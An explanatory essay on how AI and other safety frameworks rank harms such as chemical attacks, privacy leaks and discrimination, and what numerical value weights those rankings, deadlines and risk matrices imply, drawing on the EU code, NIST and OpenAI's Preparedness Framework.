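# How safety frameworks rank harms, and the value weights their rankings imply

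## What it means for a framework to rank one harm below another

A safety framework is a document in which a company, standards body or government sets out which harms to look for, how to judge their severity, and what to do about them. Such frameworks exist for machinery, medicines, aircraft and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Most cover several kinds of harm, such as deaths, injuries, financial loss, privacy breaches, discrimination and environmental damage. No organisation can give all of these the same attention, so the people who write a framework put some ahead of others. They usually do this through lists, tiers and deadlines, without stating how much one harm counts against another.

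### One framework, two harms

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

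Suppose a developer who has signed is worried that its new model might reveal people's medical details to strangers or help someone carry out a chemical attack.

The developer has to assess the chemical attack, however unlikely it thinks the attack is. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks are one of four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must examine. The other three are loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Privacy, like the environment, non-discrimination and public mental health, is on a longer list of examples that the developer draws on when it compiles its own candidate risks. A candidate stays on the developer's list only if it counts as systemic, which means it must be specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at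 scale through the businesses that build on the model. A leak that a much older model could also have caused will probably fail the first test, however much distress it causes, and the developer's assessment of privacy under the Code would then end.

If the privacy risk passes, the developer estimates the probability and severity of both harms and decides whether each risk is acceptable. For the chemical attack, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For privacy, it may use another test if tiers are unsuitable. After that, the same rule applies to both harms, and the developer may not release the model while either risk remains unacceptable.

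Now suppose that the chemical attack or the leak of medical details happens. If the model's involvement led to a death, the developer has ten days from learning of that involvement to send a first report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The limit is 15 days if the attack injured people without killing anyone, or if the model's involvement led to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, as a leak of medical details normally would. But if the leak came about through a serious cybersecurity breach, the limit is five days. The chemical attack therefore came first when the developer listed its risks but may come second at the reporting stage.

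The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets a much shorter deadline for the same leak. Its article *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority* gives the organisation responsible for the data 72 hours to report the breach, where feasible, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. That limit may change. In October 2026 the Council of the EU announced, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), a negotiating position on simpler data protection and cyber reporting rules. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), a Spanish news analysis, describes longer deadlines and a review of which breaches organisations must report, and adds that no obligation has changed so far. A longer deadline would not change how badly a leak hurts the person whose records got out.

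### Harm, risk and severity

The terms in these documents have fairly settled meanings, but the meanings are not always the same from one document to another. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A leaked medical record or a discriminatory hiring decision falls outside that definition unless it damages someone's health or property. AI frameworks generally use the word more broadly, to include damage to rights and institutions.

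Calling something a harm also presumes a baseline that it makes worse, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in a footnote to its guidance on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). Nobody argues about the baseline for a chemical injury, but people do for discrimination, because it is often unclear what one group's treatment should be compared against. NIST therefore picks examples in which a person ends up worse off than if there had been no AI system at all.

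A harm category is a kind of damage that a framework treats under one heading, such as privacy, physical injury or environmental damage. Drafters choose how broad to make each category. NIST, for example, has separate headings for information integrity (roughly, disinformation) and information security (roughly, hacking), which another drafter might have combined. A severity level is a labelled step on a scale of how bad an outcome is, such as "minor" or "catastrophic". A single level can include outcomes from several categories.

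Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC and NIST both define it this way, though in different words, and neither definition specifies how to combine the two. A common method is to multiply them. A one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills ten people then equals a one-in-100,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000, since both come to 0.01 expected deaths.

A framework's authors may rank a risk low because they think the outcome would be mild, or because they think it is unlikely. Only their judgement of how severe the outcome would be bears on how much the harm itself counts.

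### Six ways to put one harm ahead of another

Any feature of a framework that puts one harm ahead of another is an ordering device. There are six main ones.

| Device | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope rule | Which harms the framework covers at all | NIST left speculative risks from more advanced, future systems out of its guidance |
| Tier | Which group a harm belongs to, where each group gets its own treatment | EU signatories must always assess chemical attack, but privacy only if they find the risk systemic |
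| Severity level | How bad an outcome counts as | On one common four-step scale, a death and the total loss of equipment are both "catastrophic" |
| Threshold | How much harm it takes before somebody has to act | EU signatories must report any death their model led to, but damage to property only if it is serious |
| Deadline | How fast somebody has to act | EU signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten to report a death |
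| Priority rule | What gives way when two aims conflict | Outside evaluators of a model may have to hold back findings for longer if publication would materially increase the risk |

A scope rule is the bluntest of the six, because the framework gives no further consideration to a harm outside its scope. Scope also varies a good deal between frameworks. For example, loss of control is one of the four risks that every EU signatory must assess, but NIST's guidance has no heading for it.

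"Tier" has a second, narrower meaning in the EU code, where it refers to a level of capability within a single risk. A model might move to a higher tier for chemical weapons as it gets better at chemistry. These tiers do not rank chemical weapons against other risks.

A shorter reporting deadline for one harm than for another does not necessarily mean that a framework ranks the first harm as worse. EU reporting periods range from two to 15 days, and the period is shorter for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure than for a death. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, describes these periods as "depending on the severity of the incident", which would imply that the drafters regard the disruption as worse. It is at least as plausible that a short deadline reflects how quickly the authorities have to step in, since a failure in a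 power grid can spread while officials wait for the report.

Clear rules for prioritising one harm over another are hard to find in these documents. Samwald and colleagues ask each developer to report how it intends its model to prioritise different kinds of principles and instructions, but they leave the order to the developer. An ISO/IEC guide advises drafters to ensure that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable one, but it does not say how to resolve such conflicts. The same guide does set a strict order of priority, but for ways of reducing risk rather than for harms: safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users.

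### When the order of a list means nothing

The order in which harms appear on the page looks like a seventh device. Often it is an accident of typesetting or spelling. NIST numbers twelve risks of generative AI, as follows:

1. CBRN Information or Capabilities
2. Confabulation (false content that a model presents with confidence)
3. Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content
4. Data Privacy
5. Environmental Impacts
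6. Harmful Bias or Homogenization
7. Human-AI Configuration
8. Information Integrity
9. Information Security
10. Intellectual Property
11. Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content
12. Value Chain and Component Integration

NIST lists its risks alphabetically, so a risk's position does not show how serious NIST considers it. Weapons of mass destruction come first because their entry begins with "C", and child sexual abuse material comes eleventh because it falls under "Obscene". If NIST had called its fourth risk "Privacy" instead of "Data Privacy", that risk would have been eleventh.

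Readers can still see a ranking in such a list. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) introduced a selection from the twelve as "among the most significant risks identified by NIST", and began with weapons information and confabulation, the first two alphabetically. NIST had not called any of the twelve more significant than the rest when it set them out. It suggested only that organisations may wish to allocate resources according to the severity and likelihood of the effects, which leaves the ranking to each organisation.

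The EU code lists its four specified risks in the order CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. All four carry the same duties, so the code attaches no consequence to the order, though a reader may suspect it was deliberate because it is not alphabetical.

### Weights, stated and unstated

A weight is how much a given change in one harm counts against a given change in another when somebody has to combine the two or trade them off. Suppose a regulator can fund only one of two safeguards. The first would prevent one death, and the second would prevent the leak of 50,000 people's medical records. If the regulator chooses to prevent the death, it treats one death as at least as bad as 50,000 leaked records. Suppose it later faces the same choice with 500,000 records and protects the records. Together, the two decisions imply that it treats one death as equally bad as somewhere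 between 50,000 and 500,000 leaked records.

Nobody at the agency need have written down such a figure, or even thought of one. It is an implicit weight, meaning one that nobody stated but that a set of decisions or a framework's ordering would require if it were consistent. That condition matters because the regulator may have had other reasons for its first choice, such as a court order or doubt that the other safeguard would work. The choice would then be poor evidence of what the regulator thinks a death is worth. An ordering alone can reveal only a limited amount about the weights, and the limits can be stated formally.

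An explicit weight is a stated number that others can challenge. A scheme from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, allows for such weights. It is meant to help regulators identify uses of AI that carry significant harm or benefit. The user scores a system from 1 to 5 in each of several categories, including physical injury, privacy loss and environmental impact. SCSP leaves the weight of each category to the user because its importance may vary with the sector and context.

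The choice of weights can change which system looks worse. Suppose one system scores 2 for physical injury and 5 for privacy loss, and another scores 4 and 2. With equal weights, the totals are 7 and 6, so the first system looks worse. If physical injury counts double, the totals are 9 and 10, so the second looks worse. A user who leaves the weights out is still choosing them, because adding up the scores gives every category a weight of one.

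Procedures of this sort belong to multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a family of methods that score options on several criteria and combine the scores by a stated rule, often with explicit weights. Government economists use a more specialised tool, the value of a statistical life, to weigh money against deaths. It is the amount a government or a population is willing to spend on small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by one in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value is $10 million. This figure is an explicit weight that people can and do argue about, not the price of any particular person's life.

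Most of the ordering devices above come with no such figure, which raises three questions: what weights the rankings imply, if any; who sets them; and whether anyone can defend them to the people who bear the lower-ranked harms. On the second question, the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU safety chapter acknowledge, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online edition (*Safety & Security Chapter*), that the work required "difficult trade-offs", but they do not list them. On the third, ISO/IEC define a tolerable risk as one that is accepted in a given context on the basis of "the current values of society", but members of a society do not all hold the same values.

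## What an ordering can and cannot tell us about weights

How much a ranking reveals about weights is partly a matter of arithmetic. Most of that arithmetic starts from the additive model, a formula that combines several harms into a single figure:

V = w1·v1 + w2·v2 + ... + wn·vn

Here n is the number of harm categories, and V is the total harm from whatever an analyst is assessing, such as an AI system. Each v is a score for the damage in one category, from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst outcome the analyst considers). Each w is the weight of that category. Weights cannot be negative, and by convention they add up to 1. If a system scores 0.5 for injury and 0.2 for privacy loss, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, V is 0.35 + 0.06, or 0.41. *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM* (Danielson and Ekenberg, 2016) describes multi-criteria decision analysis, where V measures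 how good an option is, but with harms a higher V is worse.

The formula relies on the additive model's assumption that the exchange rate between two harms, meaning the amount of one treated as equal to a unit of the other, stays the same whatever happens to a third. This assumption can fail. In *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney (1975) describes a consulting firm, Woodward-Clyde, whose planners considered treating the pay of senior and junior staff as separate objectives. The planners cared about fairness between the two groups, so the profit they would give up to raise junior pay depended on how large a raise senior staff were getting. People may feel the same way about harms. If they mind a privacy breach more when its victims already live with the worst pollution, for instance, then privacy has no single weight to infer.

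### What three ranks imply

Suppose a framework ranks physical injury first, privacy loss second and environmental damage third, that this order reflects the size of their weights, and that the weights add up to 1. The weight of injury must then be at least 1/3, since it is the largest of the three, and it can be as high as 1 if the other two are zero. The weight of privacy loss lies between 0 and 1/2, and that of environmental damage between 0 and 1/3. Injury might count the same as environmental damage or a million times as much. With twelve categories, the range for the top weight widens to between 1/12 and 1.

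A ranking can still settle some comparisons. Suppose system X scores 0.8 for injury, 0.3 for privacy loss and 0.4 for environmental damage, while system Y scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Y is worse for privacy, but X is worse overall under any weights that fit the ranking. All such weights are mixtures of three extreme sets: all the weight on injury, half each on injury and privacy, or a third on each harm. X has the higher total under all three (0.80 against 0.60, 0.55 against 0.50, and 0.50 against 0.43), so it also has the higher total under any mixture of them.

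System Z scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. The ranking doesn't determine whether X or Z is worse, because X is worse if only injury counts, while Z is worse if privacy counts as much as injury (0.65 against 0.55).

A ranking is an ordinal scale, so it gives only the order of items, not the distances between them. Danielson and Ekenberg imagine someone who thinks A is slightly more important than B, and B vastly more important than C. Asked for a ranking, that person can only answer A, B, C, but so would someone who saw a huge gap between A and B and hardly any between B and C.

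Analysts who need numbers anyway often turn ranks into weights by formula. The best known is the rank-order centroid, which averages the extreme sets. For three harms, the top weight is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ÷ 3, or 0.61, and the other two come to 0.28 and 0.11. Other formulas give other answers:

| Formula | How it works for three harms | First | Second | Third | First ÷ third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
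| Equal ratio | Each weight is 0.716 times the one above it | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 2.0 |
| Rank sum | Divide 3, 2 and 1 by their total | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 3.0 |
| Sum reciprocal | Add 1, 2/3 and 1/3 to 1, 1/2 and 1/3, then divide by the total | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 3.0 |
| Rank reciprocal | Divide 1, 1/2 and 1/3 by their total | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 3.0 |
| Rank-order centroid | Average the extreme sets of weights | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 5.5 |

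The same ranking can make the first harm count from 2 to 5.5 times as much as the third, depending on the formula.

The case for the centroid comes mainly from simulations. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, compared three formulas and found the centroid the most accurate at picking the best option. In such simulations, a computer draws "true" weights at random and checks how closely decisions based on the formula match decisions based on the true weights. Danielson and Ekenberg point out that the result depends heavily on how the computer draws the true weights. The centroid suits simulated decision-makers who divide 100 points among the criteria, while rank sum suits those who give each criterion as many points as they like and rescale afterwards. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, explains that the centroid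 assumes all weights consistent with the ranking are equally likely. A simulation that draws its true weights in the same way is bound to favour it.

In *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis*, Burk and Nehring (2023) compared eight formulas with a large sample of weights that analysts had elicited from people for real decisions. The sum reciprocal came closest on average, the equal ratio did just as well on three of the four measures, and the centroid did relatively poorly. The centroid's figures of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 are therefore a convention for filling in missing weights, not a finding about what the people who ranked three harms had in mind. Even the sum reciprocal describes an average over many people and decisions, and the weights of a particular framework's drafters may be far from it.

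### A weight means nothing without a range

Even numerical weights, such as 0.8 for deaths and 0.2 for leaked medical records, are meaningless until someone states what a score of 1 represents in each category.

If the worst outcomes are ten deaths and a million leaked records, each death adds 0.08 to the total and each record adds 0.0000002. One death then equals 400,000 records. If the worst outcomes are 1,000 deaths and a million records, each death adds only 0.0008, and the same weights make one death equal to 4,000 records. (Both sums assume that every further death or record adds the same amount.)

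The reverse can also happen. Suppose someone believes that one death is as bad as 400,000 leaked records, and is assessing a system that could kill at most ten people but could leak 100 million records. The worst leak would be as bad as 250 deaths, so privacy should get a weight of 250/(250 + 10), or about 0.96. A reader who saw only the weights might think this person cared very little about deaths.

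An exchange rate avoids the problem because its units are explicit. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off this way, as how much of one objective it takes to make up for a loss on another. In 1972, Woodward-Clyde's planning committee instead gave weights to twelve objectives, and Keeney's first criticism was that the committee had not explicitly considered the range of each. Formal training of staff got a weight of 0.075, and six objectives got more. When a vice-president of one of the firm's affiliates later compared what it would be worth to move each objective from its worst level to its best, formal training came second out of ten. This was one man's judgment, and the committee had revised the list in the meantime, so the change cannot be attributed to ranges alone.

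Experiments isolate the effect better. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, describes a study from Fischer (1995), *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, in which people weighed a job's starting salary, from $25,000 to $35,000, against its vacation days. Some saw a range of 10 to 20 days and others 5 to 25. The second range is twice as wide, so vacation should get twice the weight. Both sources report that the weight did not rise at all when people simply stated how important each attribute was. If somebody judges the vacation range to be a fifth as important as the salary range in both cases, that implies a day off is worth $100 with the wide range and $200 with the narrow one. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people did adjust their weights to the range,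 but by less than the theory requires.

Baron notes that Keeney called this neglect of ranges "the most common critical mistake". Baron adds that people find it easy to say health is more important than money without paying much attention to how much health or how much money. Swing weighting, which the UK government guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends, includes the range in the question. A list of headings gives no ranges. If "privacy" is below "physical injury" on such a list, readers cannot tell whether the drafters were comparing one leaked record with one bruise, or the leak of a national health database with a mass poisoning.

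### Rules that no set of weights can reproduce

Lexical priority is a rule under which any amount of a higher-ranked harm outweighs every amount of a lower-ranked one. No finite weight has the same effect. Suppose each leaked record has a weight of 1 and each death a weight of w. For one death to outweigh any number of leaked records, w would have to be larger than every number, which is impossible. Putting all the weight on deaths does not work either, because leaks would then count for nothing even when two options caused equal numbers of deaths, whereas a lexical rule would use the leaks to break the tie.

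If a leak could affect at most 8 billion people and deaths come in whole numbers, weighting a death at more than 8 billion times one person's leaked records gives the same answers as lexical priority. But safety frameworks use probabilities, which can be arbitrarily small. A strictly lexical rule would put removing a one-in-a-trillion chance of a single death ahead of preventing a leak that is certain to expose everyone's records. Since almost any two options differ slightly in the chance that someone dies, privacy would hardly ever affect the choice.

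Danielson calls the additive model "compensatory", because a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad result on another. Methods that use thresholds or vetoes prevent this. Under the EU code's rule on release, for example, a developer cannot make up for an unacceptable risk of chemical attack by being exceptionally careful with privacy. A rule like this sets a limit for each harm, but it does not set how much of one harm would offset another when both are within their limits.

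Another common rule gives a risk the highest severity level it reaches in any category. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, applies it to a leaking pipe in an office kitchen. Talbot rates a minor injury from slipping on the water "insignificant" for people, finances and the organisation's capability, but "negligible", one step higher on the scale, for reputation, because an internal committee might look into it. The overall consequence is therefore "negligible".

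This rule ignores accumulation across harms. On a four-step scale, a system that reaches level 3 for injury, privacy and the environment gets an overall 3, the same as a system that reaches level 3 for injury and level 1 for the rest. A system at level 4 for injury and level 1 for the rest ranks above both. An additive model with positive weights can't produce these results. Raising privacy from level 1 to level 3 makes no difference when injury is already at 3, so the model would have to give privacy a weight of zero. The same argument with the harms swapped gives injury a weight of zero too.

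The highest level may be enough to decide how senior a manager should look at a problem. But it is a poor measure of total harm because it understates the harm to people who suffer several moderate harms at once.

### The case against risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix to combine severity with likelihood. Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) is the best-known critique of the practice, and even Talbot, who defends matrices, accepts its criticisms as true.

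Cox's first complaint is range compression, in which very different risks receive the same rating. Suppose a two-by-two matrix has dividing lines at a probability of 50% and at 50 deaths. Risks below both lines are rated low, those above one are medium, and those above both are high. A 40% chance of 35 deaths and a 1% chance of one death are then both rated low, although the first has 1,400 times as many expected deaths. Cox argued that typical matrices can unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

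Matrices can also put risks in the wrong order, especially when the likelier hazards are the milder ones. The same grid would rate three hazards as follows:

| Hazard | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 40% | 35 | 14 | Low |
| Gas leak | 60% | 15 | 9 | Medium |
| Explosion | 10% | 65 | 6.5 | Medium |

The fire is the largest risk but gets the lowest rating. Ranking it against the other two by coin toss would be more accurate on average, which is what Cox meant when he warned of worse-than-random decisions.

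*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) showed that rankings also depend on arbitrary design choices, such as the width of the categories and the direction of the scale. Suppose one risk scores 5 out of 5 for likelihood and 2 for severity, and another scores 3 and 4. Multiplying gives 10 and 12, so the second risk is worse. If the scales are reversed, so that 1 is the worst score, the products become 1 × 4 = 4 and 3 × 2 = 6. A lower product is now worse, so the first risk ranks as worse even though neither risk has changed.

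Whether scores are added or multiplied can also change the ranking. Talbot adds the two scores and wrongly states that multiplying them would give the same priorities. Scores of 5 and 1 rank above scores of 2 and 3 when added (6 against 5), but below them when multiplied (5 against 6).

*The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reports that a US Army matrix weights consequence by 0.6 and likelihood by 0.4, with no justification. Wall describes the Army as multiplying the weighted scores, but the printed figures are sums: the worst cell is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4, or 4.4. Multiplying would have scaled every cell by 0.24 without changing the ranking, whereas in a sum the weights help determine which risks come first. These weights compare severity with likelihood rather than one harm with another, but a ranking of harms can also rest on unexplained weights. Wall objects more broadly that likelihood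 and outcome alone leave out how much the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome. The colours and scores supply that preference, and Wall considers them meaningless if somebody other than the decision-maker chose them.

Defenders reply that critics ask too much of risk matrices. Talbot writes that a matrix gives relative priority, and that the risk manager must decide what to spend money on. *Is there value in a 'one size fits all' approach* (Nicholls and Carroll, 2017), written by two risk consultants in the process industries, likewise treats matrices as aids to communication rather than decision-making tools. It adds that tied ratings do little damage at the extremes, because an intolerable risk needs action however it compares with its neighbours, and a broadly acceptable one needs none. Ties matter in the middle, where an organisation has to decide which risks are worth reducing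 further.

This is a fair defence of an initial sort that somebody will check, but it is weaker when the rating itself has consequences. If nobody re-examines harms with low ratings, the screening has already allocated resources, and the fire in the table above would never be reconsidered. Nicholls and Carroll also advise against plotting different types of hazard on one matrix, because what counts as tolerable may differ between them. A framework that puts deaths, privacy breaches and pollution on one severity scale goes against that advice.

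### Why a low rank need not mean a low weight

A ranking often reflects other factors besides weights, such as how much it costs to reduce each harm. Suppose that a unit of harm A has a weight of 3 and a unit of harm B has a weight of 1, and that a million dollars can reduce A by one unit or B by five. Spending the money on A prevents 3 × 1 = 3 units of weighted harm, and spending it on B prevents 1 × 5 = 5. A regulator who wants to do the most good should therefore fund B first. An outsider who inferred the regulator's values from the order of funding would wrongly conclude that a unit of B has the higher weight.

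The identification problem is that several combinations of weights and circumstances produce the same ranking, so the ranking alone cannot identify the weights. In Talbot's example, a kitchen pipe rates as a low risk, yet calling a plumber costs so little that the organisation may as well fix the pipe at once. Wall makes the general point that choosing well requires knowing how much each option would reduce the risk and what it would cost.

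An outsider who knows the costs can infer more about the weights. If the regulator funds B first at those prices, a unit of A counts at most five times as much as a unit of B. Suppose B later becomes harder to reduce, so that a million dollars removes only two units, and the regulator switches to A. A unit of A must then count at least twice as much as a unit of B. Together, the two decisions show that the ratio is between two and five, a range that includes the true figure of three. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. It requires several choices, known effects, and a decision-maker who had no other reason to switch.

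When a safety framework ranks a harm low, there are usually possible reasons other than a low value weight. Drafters may rank a terrible harm low because they think it is improbable. An analyst who cannot score a harm has to leave it out of the additive model, which has the same result as giving it a weight of zero, even if nobody thinks the harm is unimportant. A harm may also rank low because another body is responsible for it. For example, drafters may give less attention to leaked medical records in an AI framework because data protection authorities already deal with them.

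Some ordering devices are better evidence of weights than others. An order of funding depends partly on cost, and a scope rule may reflect jurisdiction. Severity levels should be the best evidence, since an assessor rates likelihood separately, but likelihood can still affect the severity rating. Talbot advises rating the worst credible outcome instead of the worst possible one. Somebody who slips in the kitchen could die, but he does not consider death a credible result, so an assessor who follows him would normally rate the slip as a minor injury. The small chance of death has then lowered the severity level as well as the likelihood.

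An analyst who can talk to the decision-maker can work around some of these difficulties. Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in a passage that Baron quotes, recommend pointing out any contradictions and repeating the questions until the answers fit together. They write that people usually feel less sure of some answers than of others, and can revise those without giving up anything they feel strongly about. An analyst who has only a published framework cannot do this. The EU code puts a chemical attack ahead of a privacy leak when developers list their risks, but can put the leak first when they report incidents. The text alone doesn't show whether the drafters would correct one of those orderings or had a good reason for each.

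## How AI safety frameworks order harms in their texts

The EU code has published criteria for its list of risks, but the measure that sets its reporting deadlines gives no reasons for them.

### How the EU code sorts risks

Samwald and colleagues start with five unranked types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Privacy and non-discrimination are fundamental rights in EU law, so at this stage they do not rank below chemical weapons.

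When a developer that follows the code identifies a model's risks, it must consider the four specified risks. It compiles the other candidates itself, so it may overlook privacy or judge in good faith that privacy is not a systemic risk.

The drafters chose the four by considering the types of risk, their nature, their sources and international approaches to the subject. "Nature" includes the three tests that every systemic risk must pass, plus six other characteristics. A risk is more likely to be systemic if it grows with a model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, takes effect quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do disproportionate damage. An engineered pathogen fits nearly all six. A biased model that screens job applicants for most large employers clearly fits one, since the harm grows with the model's reach, but the harm is gradual and a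 more capable model may well be less biased.

None of the six depends directly on how many people suffer or how badly. The amount of harm matters mainly in one of the three compulsory tests, a pass-or-fail requirement that the risk have a significant impact on the EU market.

The drafters also had limited freedom. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's edition of the code, they explain that the AI Act defines systemic risk mainly by its link to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and that they wrote the code for about five to 15 companies. That definition largely excludes harms that hundreds of ordinary models can cause. They also describe the code as one part of a larger body of EU law. Data protection and equality laws long predate the code, but hardly any older law deals with losing control of an AI model.

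Every signatory must still consider some forms of discrimination, because the specified risk of harmful manipulation covers exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or religion. No specified risk covers bias in hiring.

### Why the deadlines give a different order

The reporting deadlines apply after something has gone wrong. If they reflect how urgently the authorities must intervene, their order should depend on what could happen while a report is pending.

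| First report due within | Incident the model led to | What could happen in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The failure spreads to hospitals and networks that depend on it |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's parameters | Attackers use the same flaw elsewhere, or copies of the model multiply |
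| 10 days | A death | The model endangers other users in the same way |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | The damage continues, though often more slowly |

These limits probably don't measure how bad each incident is. If they did, a serious cybersecurity breach that hurt nobody would be worse than a death. One death would also be just as bad as 10,000, since both have a ten-day limit. Probably nobody involved in the drafting held either view.

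In the same part of the code, Samwald and colleagues explicitly require the detail of a report, and the resources a company devotes to reporting, to be appropriate to the severity of the incident. They don't explicitly tie the deadlines to severity. Later reports don't follow the order in the table either, since every incident in it requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

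The AI Act provides more evidence that urgency explains the order. Its rules for incidents with high-risk AI systems already set reporting deadlines of two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents, so the code largely carries over an existing scale. Under the Act, a breach of fundamental-rights law normally has a 15-day deadline. But a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests across several member states, must be reported within two days, sooner than a single death.

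The containment explanation fits the code's two-day limit less well, because the limit applies to irreversible disruption, which a quick report cannot undo. The report can still warn the operators of other power grids that use the same software, which is probably its purpose.

Within the 15-day group, the reporting threshold puts rights ahead of health. A company must report damage to health, property or the environment only if it is serious, but the wording for fundamental rights covers an infringement of the law without requiring it to be serious.

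### OpenAI's five criteria

Companies also write their own frameworks, where they have more freedom to choose what to cover. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sets out how the company prepares for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. Its three "Tracked Categories" are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability of AI to speed up AI research. OpenAI tests models for these capabilities before deployment. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI may not deploy it without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

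A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests of the model's capabilities can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach a set level, which OpenAI puts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
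4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

The table below applies the criteria to three harms that are not Tracked Categories. The verdicts are debatable. Those for the first criterion cover only the causal link, because severity has its own row.

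| Criterion | Biased hiring model | Leak of medical records | Emissions from running models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes: testers can change the name on identical CVs | Partly: testers can try to extract personal data | No: electricity use is measurable but is not a capability |
| Severe | Probably not: one applicant's lost wages mostly go to another | Probably not: few people die of a leak | Unclear: it depends on how much climate damage to attribute to AI |
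| Net new | No: employers discriminated long before 2021 | Mostly no | No |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | No: the losses build up, and courts can award compensation | Yes: nobody can make the records secret again | Arguably yes: carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries |

All three fail at least one criterion, but only the severity criterion is about how bad the harm is. The fifth criterion comes close, since permanent damage is worse than temporary damage of the same kind, but a harm can also meet it by being sudden. A sudden harm that heals within a year can therefore pass, while an equally large harm that builds up over ten years and then heals does not.

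Whether a harm is "net new" makes no difference to its victim. A job applicant loses the same job whether a biased model or a biased manager rejects them. There is still a sensible case for the criterion, because a developer's safeguards can prevent only the harm that its model adds. The criterion may also cover an old harm, such as spying, when AI makes it possible on a new scale. In 2021, no government could cheaply read and cross-reference every message its citizens sent. If AI makes that affordable, mass surveillance at that scale is arguably net new.

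Mass surveillance could fail to meet OpenAI's severity criterion, which covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, because a population that has lost its privacy may suffer none of these on a large scale. Hiring discrimination could fail to meet it too. If a million people each lose a job to somebody less qualified, the total economic damage may be small because a million other people now have those jobs, and the definition does not include unfairness.

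A risk must meet all five criteria to become a Tracked Category, so even an extremely severe harm is excluded if it fails a criterion other than severity. For example, in April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the Tracked Categories to "Research Categories", a second group of threats that it studies but does not yet set thresholds for. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, are high. The fact that OpenAI tracks cyberattacks but not nuclear weapons therefore doesn't mean it considers a nuclear explosion less severe than a cyberattack.

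Severity determines the order in one case, where OpenAI says it prioritizes tests of biological capabilities over tests of chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe. It doesn't say how much more weight it gives a biological attack than a chemical one.

OpenAI says it sets a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". A cut-off alone cannot make attention proportional to magnitude, because a harm just below the bar gets no protection from this framework even though it is nearly as severe as one just above. OpenAI adds that its other safety work addresses many lesser harms, so its overall division of attention depends on how much of that work it does.

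### How persuasion left one framework and entered another

The earlier version of the Preparedness Framework also covered persuasion, the risk that people use models to change others' beliefs on a large scale. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, described the new version as having a sharper focus on "the specific risks that matter most".

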